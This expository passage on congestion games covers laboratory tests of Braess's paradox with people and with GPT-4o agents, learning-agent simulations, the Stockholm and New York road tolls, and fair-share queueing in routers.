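In the laboratory, researchers set the delays, so they know both the equilibrium and the optimum. Amnon Rapoport and colleagues tested Braess's paradox this way in 2009. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) describe the design, which they copied for their own experiment, in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*. Eighteen people chose routes in the same network for 40 rounds. At first the network had two routes, each with one stretch that cost 10 points per user and another that always cost 210. If nine people take each route, each person's cost is 90 + 210 = 300.

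The researchers then added a free bridge that joined the two congestible stretches. Taking the bridge replaces the 210 points with at most 180, so it is the better choice whatever the others do. But if all 18 people take it, each person's total is 180 + 180 = 360 points. The lowest possible total for the group with the bridge is 5,360 points, reached when two to four people use it. The equilibrium total is 6,480, so the price of anarchy is about 1.21.

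Without the bridge, the people split almost evenly, averaging 9.02 and 8.98 on the two routes. With it, an average of 14.8 of the 18 took the bridge over the 40 rounds, and they came closer to the equilibrium as they gained experience. At these average numbers, a trip costs about 337 points, so the bridge made them worse off, as the theory predicts. Other groups played the two networks in the opposite order and behaved the same way.

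The experiment confirms that people choose the routes that produce the paradox even when they see the result after each round. However, it is an easy case for the theory, because one choice is always best and the participants had only three routes to compare. Commuters in a city have far more routes and much less information about them.

Goodyear and colleagues replaced the people with 18 copies of GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and found that the result depended on how they described the earlier rounds. When each copy received a short summary of its own choices and of how much better the best route would have been, an average of 17.7 of the 18 took the bridge, more than among the people. When each received the full transcript, with everybody's choices and its own payoffs, only 4.7 did. The lower number did not reflect cooperation, because the copies with full transcripts switched routes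 far more often and, on the network without the bridge, tended to crowd onto one route, leaving only about 15 percent on the other.

Simpler learning programs can do better than the equilibrium, but not reliably. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, simulated programs that keep a running estimate of each route's travel time, usually take the route with the best estimate and sometimes try another at random. Some populations settled at the equilibrium of Braess's network. Others moved in cycles, jumping towards the optimum and then slowly drifting back, which gave them shorter trips on average. The cycles arose when programs learned quickly from their own trips and slowly about the routes they had not taken. But each program's designer gains by choosing the opposite settings, and the improvement almost disappeared when designers chose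 for themselves. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, gave two groups of commuters different learning speeds. In their model of the Amsterdam metro, the equilibrium is always optimal, and opening the North–South line cuts the total travel cost from 9,700 to 7,349. It also halves the gap between commuters from the west and the east, but only once everyone has adapted. Until then, the faster learners can take most of the benefit.

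### Tolls in use

Stockholm provides the cleanest test of a city toll because it introduced the charge, removed it and then brought it back. From January to July 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor, depending on the hour, each time they crossed the inner-city boundary on a weekday. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. When the trial ended, most of the traffic came back. The city reintroduced the charge permanently in August 2007, and traffic fell again by a similar amount. This pattern is hard to explain unless drivers were responding to the price.

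Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged most car drivers $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times. In the first months, the transport authority counted roughly a tenth fewer vehicles entering the zone than it would have expected without the charge. Economists who compared Google Maps data for New York with data for other American cities estimated that speeds in the zone rose by about 15 percent. Traffic also sped up on roads leading to the zone. The charge does not seem to have moved congestion onto those roads, probably because many people gave up the whole car trip and not just its last part.

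None of this shows that either charge is close to optimal. A marginal-cost toll differs from road to road and changes with traffic, but these charges are the same whether a driver crosses the boundary and parks or spends an hour in the busiest streets. For a driver who values an hour at $30, a $9 charge is worth 18 minutes. Under the planners' formula, that is the right toll for a trip that loses four and a half minutes to congestion, so the charge is too low for trips that lose more time and too high for trips that lose less. New York did not calculate its charge this way. It had planned to charge $15 but cut the price before the scheme began, and one main purpose of the money is to pay for public transport.

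The charges also work differently from the tolls in the theorems. In most of the models, the number of trips is fixed and a toll only moves drivers to other routes. In both cities, much of the effect came from people who stopped driving into the centre. Whether that is a gain depends on how much those trips were worth to them, which traffic counts and speeds do not measure. A city could learn more by trying several prices and recording who stops driving at each.

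Models of real networks suggest two further difficulties. On England's main roads, Roocroft and colleagues found that some areas would benefit noticeably from better routing even though the country as a whole would not. Drivers would pay the highest tolls in other areas, so some people would pay mainly for others' benefit. In a simulation of Zurich with 525 road links and 14,178 trips, *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) reports that the effect of a toll per kilometre depends on how the planner compares one group's losses with another's. The toll rate at which the network did worst also changed with this comparison, and traffic data alone cannot show which comparison is right.

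### Intervention rules in practice

There seems to be no comparable trial of an intervention rule on a working network. Park and van der Schaar developed their rules mathematically, as did Canzian and colleagues. The closest thing to a test is the Wi-Fi experiment by Patras and colleagues. They programmed the cheating station themselves, so the experiment could not show whether people would stop cheating once they knew about the punishment.

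Many Linux-based home routers use relatives of Shenker's Fair Share queueing. They divide a link evenly between the connections with data to send, so a connection that sends too fast mostly delays its own packets. Engineers introduced this to keep delays short for calls and games. It protects other users from such a connection, but it sets no target for total use, and a user can get a larger share by opening more connections.
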